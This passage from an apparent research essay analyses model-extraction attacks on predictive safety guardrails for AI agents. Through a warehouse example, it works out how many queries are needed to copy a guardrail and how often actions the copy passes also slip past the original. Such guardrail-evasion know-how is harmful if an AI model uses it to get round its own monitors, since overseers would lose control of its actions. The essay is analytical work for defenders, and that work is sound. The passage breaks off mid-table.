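| Tramèr and colleagues | Logistic regression for income, on Amazon | Probabilities | 1,485 | $0.15 | 100% agreement on tested inputs |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Decision tree for credit, on BigML | Class and confidence | 1,150 | Set by the model's owner | 100% agreement on tested inputs |
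| Tramèr and colleagues | Small neural networks, run locally | Class only | 108,200 on average | – | 99.16% agreement on test data |
| Papernot and colleagues | Network for digits, on MetaMind | Class only | 6,400 | Not given | 67.00% accuracy (original 94.97%) |
| Orekondy and colleagues | Image-analysis service | Probabilities | Priced in dollars | From $30 | "Reasonable" |
| Truong and colleagues | Network for SVHN, run locally | Probabilities | 2 million | – | 95.2% accuracy (original 96.2%) |
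| Truong and colleagues | Network for CIFAR-10, run locally | Probabilities | 20 million | – | 88.1% accuracy (original 95.5%) |
| Milli and colleagues, as reported by Oksuz and colleagues | Small network for digits | Gradients | 10 | – | 95% accuracy |

At fifty questions a day, the contractor could send 650 queries in two weeks and 6,400 in about four months, but 108,200 would take nearly six years and 20 million about 1,100 years. At Amazon's 2016 price, 108,200 predictions would have cost $11 and 20 million would have cost $2,000. Judging by these prices, a fee per question does little to stop a copier unless it is far higher than what ordinary services charged, whereas a cap on the number of questions can rule out the longer attacks.

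### Probabilities and bare verdicts

Tramèr and colleagues copied the same kinds of model with and without probabilities, which gives a fairly clean measure of what the probabilities are worth. The averages were:

| Original | With probabilities | With classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 queries, complete agreement | 827 queries, over 99% agreement |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 queries, complete agreement | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% agreement |
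| Small neural network | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 queries, 99.16% agreement |

(The paper prints the last figure as an error rate, but it is evidently a rate of agreement.) Copying took 20 to 100 times as many queries when the probabilities were withheld. For two of the three kinds of model, the true factor is probably higher, because the copy made from classes was also a little worse.

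The gap might be smaller for a consequence predictor, because it returns only one number per query and the operator has less to withhold. A classifier with five classes returns five probabilities per query, and each gives the copier an equation.

Rounding probabilities weakens an extraction attack less than withholding them. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of multiclass regressions to four or five decimal places, the attack worked as well as before. At two or three places it became weaker, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only classes. A predictor that answers in whole per cents rounds to two decimal places. If the result carries over, such answers are much closer in usefulness to exact probabilities than to verdicts without probabilities for someone copying the predictor.

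An operator can also unintentionally reveal more than a probability. Suppose the guardrail blocks a reorder point of 10 boxes and adds that 25 would have passed. This is a counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that would have received a different answer. If 25 is the lowest value that passes, the copier has found the exact threshold with one query. Searching the range from 0 to 1,000 with only pass-or-block answers would take ten. Oksuz and colleagues report that Aïvodji and colleagues copied models of people's income with about 93% fidelity, using 1,000 queries that each returned a counterfactual. But in another study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, explanations that marked the importance of single pixels were useless for copying image models.

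### What the copier already has

Truong and colleagues measured how much the copier's own data matters before they tried copying a model without any. Their original model classified CIFAR-10 with 95.5% accuracy, and they copied it using pictures from three other collections. CIFAR-100, which comes from the same stock of small pictures, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. SVHN, a collection of digits, gave 66.6%, and MNIST, a collection of black-and-white handwritten digits, gave 37.2%. These were the best results from the training settings they tried.

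The choice of data matters less when the task is easy. A copy trained on the SVHN model's answers to random noise still reached 84% accuracy on real digits. Papernot and colleagues also queried with noise but saw only the predicted classes, and their copies failed to learn. The two experiments differed both in the kind of answers returned and in the models being copied, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered more.

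Truong and colleagues conclude that for a complex task, the copier needs data similar to the original's, and that collecting it might cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* similarly argues that low query counts are due in large part to the data the attacker started with. In the warehouse, the supplier may have years of order and delivery records, which it can use to write proposals like the agent's. Someone trying to copy a predictor for an unfamiliar field, such as the side effects of new industrial processes, would start with much less data and might not even know what a typical proposal looks like.

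A copier can also start from a model that someone else has already trained. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examines the *Knockoff Nets* attack, notes that the attackers built on public pretrained networks and received a complete list of probabilities for each query. The pretrained networks had already learned to recognise shapes and textures from large collections of images, so the queries only had to teach them the original's categories. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the re-examination found that the attack worked well even with a different architecture, as long as both the original and the copy used pretrained networks. The $30 price therefore excludes most of the work that went into the copy.

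Someone copying a consequence predictor that reads text is in a similar position. They can start from a public language model, which has already learned English, what a warehouse is and that orders take time to arrive, so the copy doesn't have to learn these from the original's outputs. They would probably need fewer than the millions of queries that Truong and colleagues needed with no data and no trained model to build on. It is harder to tell from experiments on pictures how much a public model has already learned about the harms of proposed actions, and how closely its predictions match the original's.

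### Which questions the copier asks

In theory, active learning lets a copier use far fewer queries by choosing cases near the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues compared random queries with an adaptive method, which trains a rough copy, queries the original on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and then retrains the copy. The adaptive method needed far fewer queries than random querying for linear models and multiclass regressions, but it gave little benefit for neural networks at the numbers of queries they tested. Networks have more complicated boundaries between classes, and a copier may need a great many points close to a boundary to locate it.

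A predictor that reads text is more like the last case than the others. Still, the choice of questions mattered in other ways:

- BigML accepted queries with some features left blank, which let Tramèr and colleagues uncover a tree from the top down. For a tree with 318 leaves, trained on tax records, this cut the count from 101,057 queries to 29,609.
- Papernot and colleagues, in a test on a network of their own, stopped doubling their whole collection in every round and extended only a random sample of it. Over ten rounds this takes 3,600 queries where full doubling takes 102,400. Agreement with the original, measured after nine rounds, fell from 89.28% to 82.90%.
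- Truong and colleagues had to divide their queries between training the copy and improving the generator. Rough guidance for the generator was the better bargain. The copy reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries, but took 20 million when they spent more on guiding the generator precisely.

The second result is perhaps the most useful for judging a quota, because a copier who can't make enough queries for the full attack may still be able to get a somewhat worse copy with a small fraction of that number.

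### Agreement on ordinary data and everywhere else

How much worse a copy may be depends on its use, and also on where one measures it. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. They used test data, which resemble the real inputs that the original was trained on, and they used inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible values. These are their results for a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights, copied with the help of probabilities:

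| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement across the input space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

With 1,112 queries, the copy disagrees with the original on 1.8% of the test data but on 5.7% of the input space. Looking only at the test data would therefore make the copy seem much closer to the original than it is. The difference shrinks with more queries and is gone at 11,125.

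Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern when they copied multiclass regressions from class labels alone, and they suggest a reason. Real data tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes, because training pushes the boundaries into the empty space between groups of examples. A copy can therefore misplace a boundary slightly and still classify nearly all real examples as the original does. Random inputs also fall in the empty space, where the two models disagree.

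The supplier cares about proposals close to the original's threshold, so the higher of the two figures is the wrong one to use. The lower one may also overstate how well the copy matches the original there, since most random inputs aren't close to a boundary either. Even at 98.17% agreement, the copy and the original differ on 183 out of 10,000 proposals. If 100 of the 10,000 are harmful, as in the earlier example, the copy could be wrong about every one of them.

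The difference doesn't always go in this direction. One of the decision trees that Tramèr and colleagues copied separates spam from other email. When their queries left no features blank, their copy agreed with the original on 100.00% of random inputs but only 87.20% of the test data. The leaves that the attack missed must take up almost none of the input space, yet about one real email in eight ends up in them. Something similar could happen to a copier who asks about every reorder point from 0 to 1,000 when nearly all real proposals are below 50.

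Anyone measuring the fidelity of a copied predictor that reads text has to choose a collection of proposals to test it on. Random inputs aren't useful because nearly all random strings of letters are gibberish, and it doesn't matter whether two models agree about gibberish.

### Why the counts can't be ranked

The experiments in the table were run under different conditions, so an attack that used ten queries isn't necessarily better than one that used 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues give a similar warning about their own field, where results obtained under different conditions are "not a single leaderboard". They describe each attack by six things: its goal, what the attacker knows about the model, what the predictions contain, how the attacker gets explanations, what other data and knowledge the attacker has, and how many queries the attacker may send and whether later ones can depend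 on earlier answers. Two query counts are comparable only if the other conditions that matter to the goal are the same. Researchers call nearly all of these attacks "black-box", but the term covers both services that return one class and services that return a full gradient.

The papers also measure success differently. Tramèr and colleagues report how often the copy and the original agree, while Truong and colleagues report how often the copy is right. Accuracy figures still put limits on the rate of agreement. If the original is right on 95.5% of CIFAR-10 and the copy on 88.1%, both must be right on at least 83.6% of the pictures, so they agree at least that often. They agree on at most 92.6%, which happens if the copy also repeats all the original's mistakes. The accuracy figures don't show where in this range the copy falls, which matters a great deal to the supplier, who needs those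 mistakes.

Reported query counts can also be incomplete. Truong and colleagues point out that their budgets leave out the queries used to find good training settings, and early tests suggested that the results are sensitive to these settings. A real copier would need queries for the failed attempts too. The training method can matter as much as the query budget. With the same 20 million queries, changing how disagreement was measured during training lowered the copy's accuracy from 88.1% to 76.7%. Their reproduction of a rival method called MAZE reached only 45.6%, well below what its inventors had reported.

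Query counts can be hard to compare even on the same task. Oksuz and colleagues report that Miura and colleagues used gradients to copy a CIFAR-10 model to 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, an eightfold saving compared with the 20 million for their reproduction of Truong and colleagues' method. But Truong and colleagues themselves reported that their method reached 85% after about 10 million queries, so the saving may be closer to fourfold.

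The most trustworthy comparisons change one condition and keep the rest the same. Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing explanations this way, by running the same attacker with and without them and reporting the difference. Truong and colleagues' test of different picture collections comes fairly close to this standard. So does Tramèr and colleagues' comparison of probabilities with classes alone, although the method of attack had to change along with the answers. Their factor of 20 to 100 for probabilities therefore deserves more weight than any single count in the table, at least for models as small as the ones they tested.

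### From small classifiers to language models

Extraction attacks have since targeted a wider range of systems. Zhao and colleagues list attacks on image generators, on models that combine pictures and text, and on parts of self-driving cars, and they cite low-cost imitations of a commercial chat model. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of language models in commercial use. This layer is part of the original model, whereas an imitation only behaves like the original, but one layer can't produce a verdict without the others.

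Query counts are also a poorer measure of how much a copier can learn when the target is a language model. A digit classifier takes one small picture and returns one class or ten probabilities, while a language model can take a page of text and return another page. By the counting argument, a long answer can carry thousands of times as much information as a verdict, so a few thousand conversations with a chat model may teach a copier more than a few million verdicts. A consequence predictor's answers would be unusually short for a language model today, which would limit what a copier learns from each query. Its operator would lose that advantage by letting it explain its reasoning at length.

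Among published extraction targets, the moderation of commercial chat systems is probably the closest to a guardrail's verdicts. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports an imitation that matched these systems' rules at a rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees, though it copied rules about content and not forecasts of consequences.

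## Can foresight be copied, or only verdicts?

A copy could return the right verdicts without being able to forecast what an action leads to. That would be enough for the supplier, who only needs to know which actions the original would approve. The contractor needs the forecasts, and so does anyone who hopes the copy will work on actions unlike those in its training data.

The closest evidence comes from developers who openly copied predictors by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another, usually larger model (the teacher). Extraction is much the same, but it is done without the owner's consent and usually with fewer and less detailed answers.

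### Predictors distilled by their own developers

*SafePred* protects agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Before each action, a language model writes down how the screen will change, how the action will affect the rest of the task, and which safety rules it would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives advice and tries again. The developers collected 1,575 of these predictions from large models, among them Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-Max. They used 1,417 of them to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, which took about nine hours on four graphics processors. Then they had different predictors guard the same agent on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety test for such agents:

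| Predictor | Tasks without a rule violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% |
| Two public models without fine-tuning | 92% and 93% | 23% and 19% |
| Fine-tuned student | 94% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Max, one of the teachers | 99% | 35% |

On rule violations, Qwen3-Max improved on having no guardrail by 12 points, and the student improved on it by 7. But the public models improved on it by 5 or 6 points without any distillation. With 100 tasks, each point is one task, so the student's extra one or two points could easily be chance. The agent completed 13 more tasks with Qwen3-Max than with no guardrail, but only one more with the student. The paper's conclusion describes the student's safety as comparable to Qwen3-Max's. Elsewhere the paper compares it to that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker teacher, which fits the numbers better.

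The test conditions were also fairly favorable to the student. Its training examples came from OS-Harm too, and the developers describe splitting the data by example rather than by task, so the student may have trained on predictions about the same tasks it was tested on. It also learned from complete answers, which included predicted changes, violated rules and reasons, while someone copying a predictor might get only verdicts. The developers measured how the agent behaved, so their results don't show how often the student and teacher agreed.

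*SeerGuard*, which protects agents on mobile phones, used about a hundred times as much data. It fine-tuned a public 8-billion-parameter model, which can read screenshots, on 148,000 examples. Larger teacher models supplied many of the labels, explanations and invented cases, while 48,000 of the examples are yes-or-no questions about the next screen, with answers from an existing dataset. Training raised the model's accuracy on questions of this kind from 70.2% to 76.2%. GPT-5.1, which wasn't one of the teachers, scored 72.7%, and people scored 83.2%. So training can give a small model some foresight, although the experiment doesn't separate the teachers' contribution from the dataset's.

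The *SeerGuard* results suggest that predicting outcomes and judging their danger are partly separate skills. The developers also tested MobileWorld, a version of the same public model that others had fine-tuned to predict how screens change. It predicted the next screen slightly better than the untuned model (71.4%) but was worse at spotting dangerous sequences of actions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.594, compared with 0.667 for the untuned model and 0.723 for *SeerGuard*.

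*DreamGuard* trains a small network on recorded agent runs instead of a teacher's predictions. The network first learns to predict what an agent will observe next, then learns from labels which steps are dangerous. The developers trained it on one benchmark and tested it on others to measure how well it handles unfamiliar cases. On one of these tests, the full version flagged 77.2% of the dangerous runs and 9.8% of the safe ones. A version trained only on the labels flagged all the dangerous runs, but also 92% of the safe ones.

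Someone who collects only verdicts is in much the same position as the developers of that second version. Records of what followed each action, such as the supplier's own order and delivery records, could provide what the verdicts leave out.

### When the original's foresight is poor

A copy can't take over foresight that the original doesn't have. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* examines how good the predictions are and what agents do with them. In the first experiment, agents built on four different language models carried out digital office work and simulated household tasks. Each agent worked without predictions, with predictions it could consult if it chose to, and with a guardrail that checked its actions and could block them. These are the scores without predictions and with the compulsory check:

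| Agent's model | Safety score, digital work (0–100) | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four agents safer in digital work, though three of them completed less of it. In the household tasks, it clearly helped one agent and made the other three do slightly or considerably worse.

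A second experiment tested the predictions on recorded runs, so the agents' reactions couldn't affect the result. Seven models predicted whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would be dangerous. They looked up to six actions ahead in digital tasks and three in household tasks. Most actions are harmless, so "safe" is usually the right answer, and many models were accurate overall even though they missed many of the dangers. Several also missed more dangers when they had to look beyond the first action.

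Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed changes in the warehouse are harmful, and that the original flags 20 of these along with 10 harmless ones. It is right about 96% of the changes but misses 30 of the 50 harmful ones. A copy that reproduced its answers perfectly would miss the same 30, so it would overlook most shortages if the contractor used it as a forecaster, but it would still give the supplier exactly what it wanted.

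Real copies are imperfect, and they probably pick up regular mistakes more easily than isolated ones. If the original underestimates every shortage that takes more than a month to develop, a copy can learn that pattern from its answers. If the original misjudges one oddly worded proposal, the copy will tend to treat that proposal like similar ones and get it right. Avoiding these isolated mistakes makes the copy's forecasts more accurate but makes it less reliable for predicting what the original will let through.

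In a third experiment, with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the researchers kept the guardrail's risk judgements but replaced its explanations with unrelated text. The safety score rose by 3.5 points and the completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the judgements and the advice, the safety score was even higher, at 90.1, but an agent that gets almost nothing done also breaks few rules, and the completion score was only 13.7 out of 100.

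A good safety score is therefore weak evidence that a copied guardrail has any foresight. Forecasts seem to matter more for finding another way to do the task, and this is where the student in *SafePred* was furthest behind its teacher. Perhaps the student could tell when to object but was less able to suggest what the agent should do instead.

### Style, knowledge and what the student already knew

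Researchers who copied chat models had already disagreed about what imitation passes on. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned public models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often liked the imitations as much as the original. But in tests of knowledge and programming, the imitations had gained little or nothing, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style more than its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that starting from a better public model would help more than further imitation.

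Later results look much more favourable to the copier. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a public model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, each with reasoning written out by a Google model. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 27% to 50%. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 examples did only a little better.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, measures how a student's quality depends on its size, its data and its teacher. When a teacher already exists, learning from it works better than ordinary training on text, until the amount of computation passes a threshold that grows with the student's size. This applies to a copier, because the operator has already paid for the teacher. However, these students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next fragment of text,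 which contain far more information than a single estimate of harm.

The student's prior knowledge can explain both sets of results. A thousand worked problems can't contain much mathematics, but they can show a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics how to use it, for example by working in steps and checking the result. The smaller models could likewise learn a style from ChatGPT's answers, but not the many facts that they lacked and the answers never mentioned.

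Suppose a student lacks 10,000 facts of 20 bits each, or 200,000 bits in total. An answer in whole per cents carries at most 6.66 bits, so by the counting bound the copier needs at least 30,000 answers, and the questions have to touch on every one of these facts. By contrast, a general habit, such as reporting 20% where the best estimate is 3.7%, affects so many answers that a student could pick it up from a small sample.

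In the warehouse, a few hundred answers might be enough to teach a public language model how cautious the original is. But the public model has no information about the tape manufacturer's three-week closure in August, and it can learn this from the original only if some questions concern August. The copier could check for such gaps by leaving one subject, such as deliveries from abroad, out of the training data and testing the copy on it. If the copy does well on that subject, it must be using information it already had or something general it learned from the other answers.

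A few examples may therefore be enough to copy a predictor where public models are already strong. A copier needs more answers from a predictor whose knowledge goes beyond that of public models, and an operator has more reason to restrict such a predictor.

### A short theory and a long calculation

The Scientist AI design of 2025 suggests that the missing knowledge might be small even then. It divides the predictor into a world model, which proposes theories of how the world works, and an inference machine, which calculates probabilities from them. Its designers argue that the theories can be short even though the calculations take a great deal of computing power. For example, the basic laws of fluid motion fit on a page, but forecasting the weather with them takes a supercomputer.

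The theory of a warehouse might consist of a few rules about daily demand, delivery times and late lorries. If no formula gives the risk of a shortage, the predictor can simulate many months and count how often the tape runs out. For a risk p and a relative error r (the standard error divided by p), the number of simulated months is about

$$n \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

Rarer harms need more simulation to estimate with the same relative error. Estimating a risk of 3% to within half a percentage point, a relative error of one sixth, takes about 1,200 simulated months, while a risk of 0.1% takes about 36,000. A computer can simulate that many months of tape orders in seconds, but not that many runs of a chemical plant.

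If the argument is right, the copier may need fewer answers than the size of the original suggests, so limiting queries would offer less protection. Suppose the original has a billion bits of weights, but the copier lacks only a theory that takes a million bits to write down. If each answer is a whole-number percentage, the counting bound falls from 150 million answers to about 150,000.

The answers, however, contain the probabilities of shortages, not the rules that produced them. The copier has to infer the rules from the answers, and several sets of rules may fit. Even a very short missing fact can be hard to find. The hidden exception in the network, for example, takes 80 bits to specify but up to 10²⁴ queries to locate.

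A copier who found the theory would still have to use it to calculate consequences. They could run a simulation for every question, or simulate many cases in advance and train a network on the results, which is how the Scientist AI's designers intend to train their own inference machine. Neither method requires further queries, so the copier would be limited by how much computing power they can buy instead of by the operator's query budget.

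The copier can also save computation by querying the original. If a simulation takes the operator an hour, the copier gets the result with one query. The saving is limited to the cases the copier asks about and those a student model can interpolate between them.

How much of this applies depends on the field. Short theories are plausible where a few laws govern everything, as in mechanics. The August closure, the reliability of each haulier and the side effects of thousands of chemicals are closer to a long list of facts that no theory can shorten much. The Scientist AI's division into two parts is also still a plan. The language models behind today's predictive guardrails mix facts and methods of calculation in the same weights, so there is no separate short theory for a copier to recover.

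### Inputs and computation hidden from the copier

The copier may not see all the inputs the original predictor uses. The predictor in *SafePred* receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps. Someone watching the guardrail from outside might see only the proposed action and the verdict.

Suppose the original passes a cut in the reorder point to 10 boxes if a lorry is due on Monday, and blocks it otherwise. The copier can't see the delivery schedule, and a lorry is due in 30% of cases. The best possible copy always answers "block", and it disagrees with the original 30% of the time. More generally, if v is the part of the input that the copier sees and q(v) is the share of such cases that the original passes, the disagreement is at least

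$$\nu_{\text{hidden}} = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\min\{q(v),\,1-q(v)\}\big]$$

where 𝔼 denotes the average over cases. More answers of the same kind can't reduce this figure. The copier has to find out the hidden input or learn to guess it from something visible.

Experiments with *DreamGuard* show how much a run's history can matter. For example, an agent may find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and create a public link, and the last step is alarming mainly because of the first two. One version of the guardrail received only the instruction, the current observation and the proposed action. It flagged every dangerous run in the test but also 73.7% of the safe ones, while the version that kept track of the run flagged 9.8% of the safe ones. The predictor in *SeerGuard* uses the current screen and the action as its inputs, so a copier who can see the screen has the same information about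 the situation.

A copier who directly questions a predictor like the Scientist AI supplies the context, so they don't have to guess the history. But the operator's safety rules may still be hidden from them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* compares predictors given the full rules for a task, rules extracted from a set of training tasks, or, for household tasks only, general safety advice. On the household tasks, the pattern of high accuracy but poor detection of dangers was most noticeable when predictors lacked the full rules. A copier who reconstructs the rules from verdicts would be in roughly the same position as a predictor given extracted rules.

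The original may also do a lot of computation before it answers. In *SafePred*, an average task took about 133,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) without a guardrail, 248,000 with Qwen3-Max as the predictor and 224,000 with the student. The student is smaller and uses less computation per token, but it still had to read and write nearly as many tokens. A copy that gives its verdict immediately would avoid most of this computation, but it would have to do the whole forecast in a single pass through the network.

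More computation doesn't always help. In the tests on recorded runs, neither predicting the outcome directly nor working through the steps in between was consistently better. When Qwen3.5-27B looked six actions ahead with the full rules, the step-by-step method was more accurate overall but caught fewer dangers. But the Scientist AI's designers intend their system to become more accurate as it uses more computing power. If they succeed, an operator could run it for several minutes on each answer, and a copier with less computing power would fall behind on the hardest questions.

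The mathematics students learned to work through problems at length because their training data contained the reasoning. A predictor that returns only a probability doesn't reveal its reasoning, but a copier could have a public model write several lines of reasoning for each question, then train the copy on those that end near the original's number. Some of these would reach the right number for the wrong reasons, and the copy would learn from them too. It could then match the original on the questions it trained on but give different answers to new ones.

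## How often does the original agree with the copy?

Suppose the supplier's copy agrees with the original on 99.99% of proposed changes. The supplier lists 10,000 changes that would overfill the storeroom, and the copy passes 109 of them. The original might pass only nine of those 109, despite the high overall agreement.

This can happen if the 10,000 harmful changes are part of a million proposals. The original wrongly passes ten of the harmful ones, and the copy passes nine of those ten. The copy also passes 1% of the 9,990 that the original blocks, or about 100. If the two models agree on every harmless proposal, they disagree on only 101 in a million. But nearly all of these are harmful proposals that the copy wrongly passes, so they go on the supplier's shortlist. If all 101 disagreements were about harmless proposals instead, fidelity would be the same, but every harmful change that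 the copy passed would also pass the original.

### What a pass from the copy is worth

Three rates determine how many of the shortlisted changes get through, and all three concern harmful actions only:

- δ is the original's miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it passes.
- r is the share of the original's misses that the copy also passes.
- ε is the copy's false-pass rate, the share of harmful actions blocked by the original that the copy passes. (In the query bounds, ε stood for disagreement on all inputs.)

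For a harmful action drawn at random, the probability that both models pass it is δr. The probability that the original blocks it and the copy passes it is (1 − δ)ε. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the original passes an action, given that the copy does, is

$$\pi \;=\; \frac{\delta r}{\delta r + (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon}$$

The transfer rate, π, is how often the original agrees with the copy. The supplier can test each action on its shortlist by submitting it to the original in a verification query. On average, it needs 1/π of these queries per success.

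Take a copy with r = 90% and ε = 1%. If the original misses one harmful action in a thousand,

$$\pi = \frac{0.0009}{0.0009 + 0.00999} \approx 8.3\%$$

and if it misses one in a million,

$$\pi = \frac{0.0000009}{0.0000009 + 0.01} \approx 0.009\%$$

| Original's miss rate | Transfer rate | Verification queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 79% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 12 |
| 0.0001% | 0.009% | 11,000 |

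At fifty questions a day, the supplier could send twelve verification questions in one day, but 11,000 would take more than seven months. Predictors built on today's language models probably belong near the top of the table, because *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* found that many of them missed a large share of the dangers.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

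$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \;=\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{r}{\varepsilon}$$

Using the copy multiplies the odds that a harmful action gets through by r/ε, which is 90 in every row of the table. This is a big improvement over sending harmful actions blindly, but the odds can still be very small if they started very small, and the improvement may not justify the queries used to train the copy.

Raising r doesn't help much, because it is already close to its maximum. With r = 100%, the transfer rate in the second row would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. The supplier has to reduce ε instead. For a pass from the copy to be right at least half the time, ε can be at most δr/(1 − δ). That limit is 0.09% if the original misses one harmful action in a thousand, and about one in 1.1 million if it misses one in a million. For the pass to be right nine times out of ten, ε can be at most a ninth of that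 limit. The copy's errors on harmful actions must therefore be at least as rare as the original's for its verdicts to be reliable.

It is also hard to confirm that false passes are that rare. If the supplier tests the copy on n harmful actions that the original blocks, and the copy passes none of them, the false-pass rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.09% takes about 3,300 such tests, and confirming a rate below one in 1.1 million takes about 3.3 million. Each test requires an answer from the original, so at fifty questions a day the second check would take more than 180 years.

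All these figures assume that the supplier draws harmful actions at random from the collection for which δ, r and ε hold. They don't apply to someone who uses the copy to search for the actions it rates as safest, because the copy may err most on those actions.

### Why two models share mistakes

If the copy's mistakes had nothing to do with the original's, r would equal ε, the formula would reduce to π = δ, and the copy would be no better than guessing. The supplier needs r to be much larger than ε, but the copy can hardly learn the original's misses one by one. If the original's miss rate is 0.1%, ten thousand answers about harmful actions contain about ten misses. At a rate of one in a million, there is a 99% chance that they contain none. The copy will repeat most of the misses only if they follow a pattern it can pick up from other answers, or if both models have the same weakness for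 some other reason.

Research on adversarial examples suggests that models often have the same weaknesses. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured how often an example made for one model also misleads another, which they called transferability. For each of several kinds of model, they trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 handwritten digits. Examples made for one logistic regression model misled the other four more than 94% of the time, and for neural networks the rate was at least 49%.

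Transfer between different kinds of model varied much more. A decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples made for other kinds of model, while a neural network misclassified between 1% and 38%. The paper also reports that altered digits misled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time when prepared on copies trained with 800 queries to those classifiers.

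According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the weakness comes from the data rather than from the way people usually train models. Data contain what they called non-robust features, patterns that help a model predict the right class but that a small change can reverse. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns even if their architectures differ, so a change that reverses one of these patterns can mislead them all.

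Something similar could happen in the warehouse. If nearly every past change labelled "seasonal adjustment" was harmless, the original may have learned to predict no harm from changes with that label. A copy can learn this from the original's answers, and a separate model could learn it from the same company records. All three might then pass a harmful change with that label.

Demontis and colleagues (2019) are known for another explanation, based on gradients. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, summarise this line of work as finding that examples are more likely to transfer between models whose gradients point in similar directions. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, a small change of length s that lowers the copy's risk estimate as fast as possible lowers the original's by about

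$$s\,\lVert g_{\text{orig}}\rVert \cos\theta$$

where g_orig is the original's gradient. If the gradients point the same way, the change has its full effect on the original, and if they are at right angles, it has almost none.

The explanation based on data applies more easily to a predictor that reads text. The one based on gradients relies on the attacker being able to make very small changes to the input, which isn't possible with sentences.

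### What a copy inherits from the original

Most experiments on transfer use separately trained models, neither of which learned from the other's answers. A copy does learn from the original's answers, which makes it more likely to share the original's mistakes, but the effect may be small. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) compared image classifiers that learned partly from a teacher model with a classifier of the same design that never saw the teacher's outputs. They altered images until the teacher misclassified them, then tested the other classifiers on those images. The classifier trained without the teacher misclassified 44.2% of them, and those that learned from the teacher misclassified 48% to 52%.

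These figures are closer to r than to π because they measure the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats. The teacher got every image wrong, so a perfect copy would have scored 100%. Distillation therefore closed only about 7% to 14% of the gap between an independent model and a perfect copy.

Ojha and colleagues confirmed with a further test that the small increase came from the teacher. Images altered to mislead an unrelated network misled distilled and independent students about equally often. Distillation made no clear difference when the teacher was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the student was a convolutional network, an older type of image model. A copier who knows the original's architecture might therefore get a copy that shares more of the original's mistakes.

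Agreement could be higher or lower in extraction than in this experiment. The students also learned from the correct labels, which would have taught them to avoid some of the teacher's mistakes. But they had the teacher's probabilities or internal signals to learn from, while a copier might see only verdicts.

Students seem to pick up a teacher's regular habits more readily. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour, and it gave the same answer for an image and a recoloured version of it 92.5% of the time. The figure was 71.3% for an independent student, and 82.1% and 79.5% for two distilled students, although their training included no recoloured images. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for an error. Its teacher was a small language model trained on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha",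 and students that learned from it picked up the misspelling. So r is probably highest for misses that come from the original's regular mistakes.

### Agreement and transfer in the same experiment

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, measured how often copies agreed with an original and how well adversarial examples transferred from them. They had up to 102,400 queries, each of which returned only the most likely class. The originals included small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothes, and the copies had the same architecture. They tried several ways of choosing the queries, including the one that Papernot, Jha and colleagues used against MetaMind. This is how two of the methods performed:

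| Original | Method | Agreement on test images | Altered images that changed the original's answer | Altered images that produced the intended wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Same as against MetaMind | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
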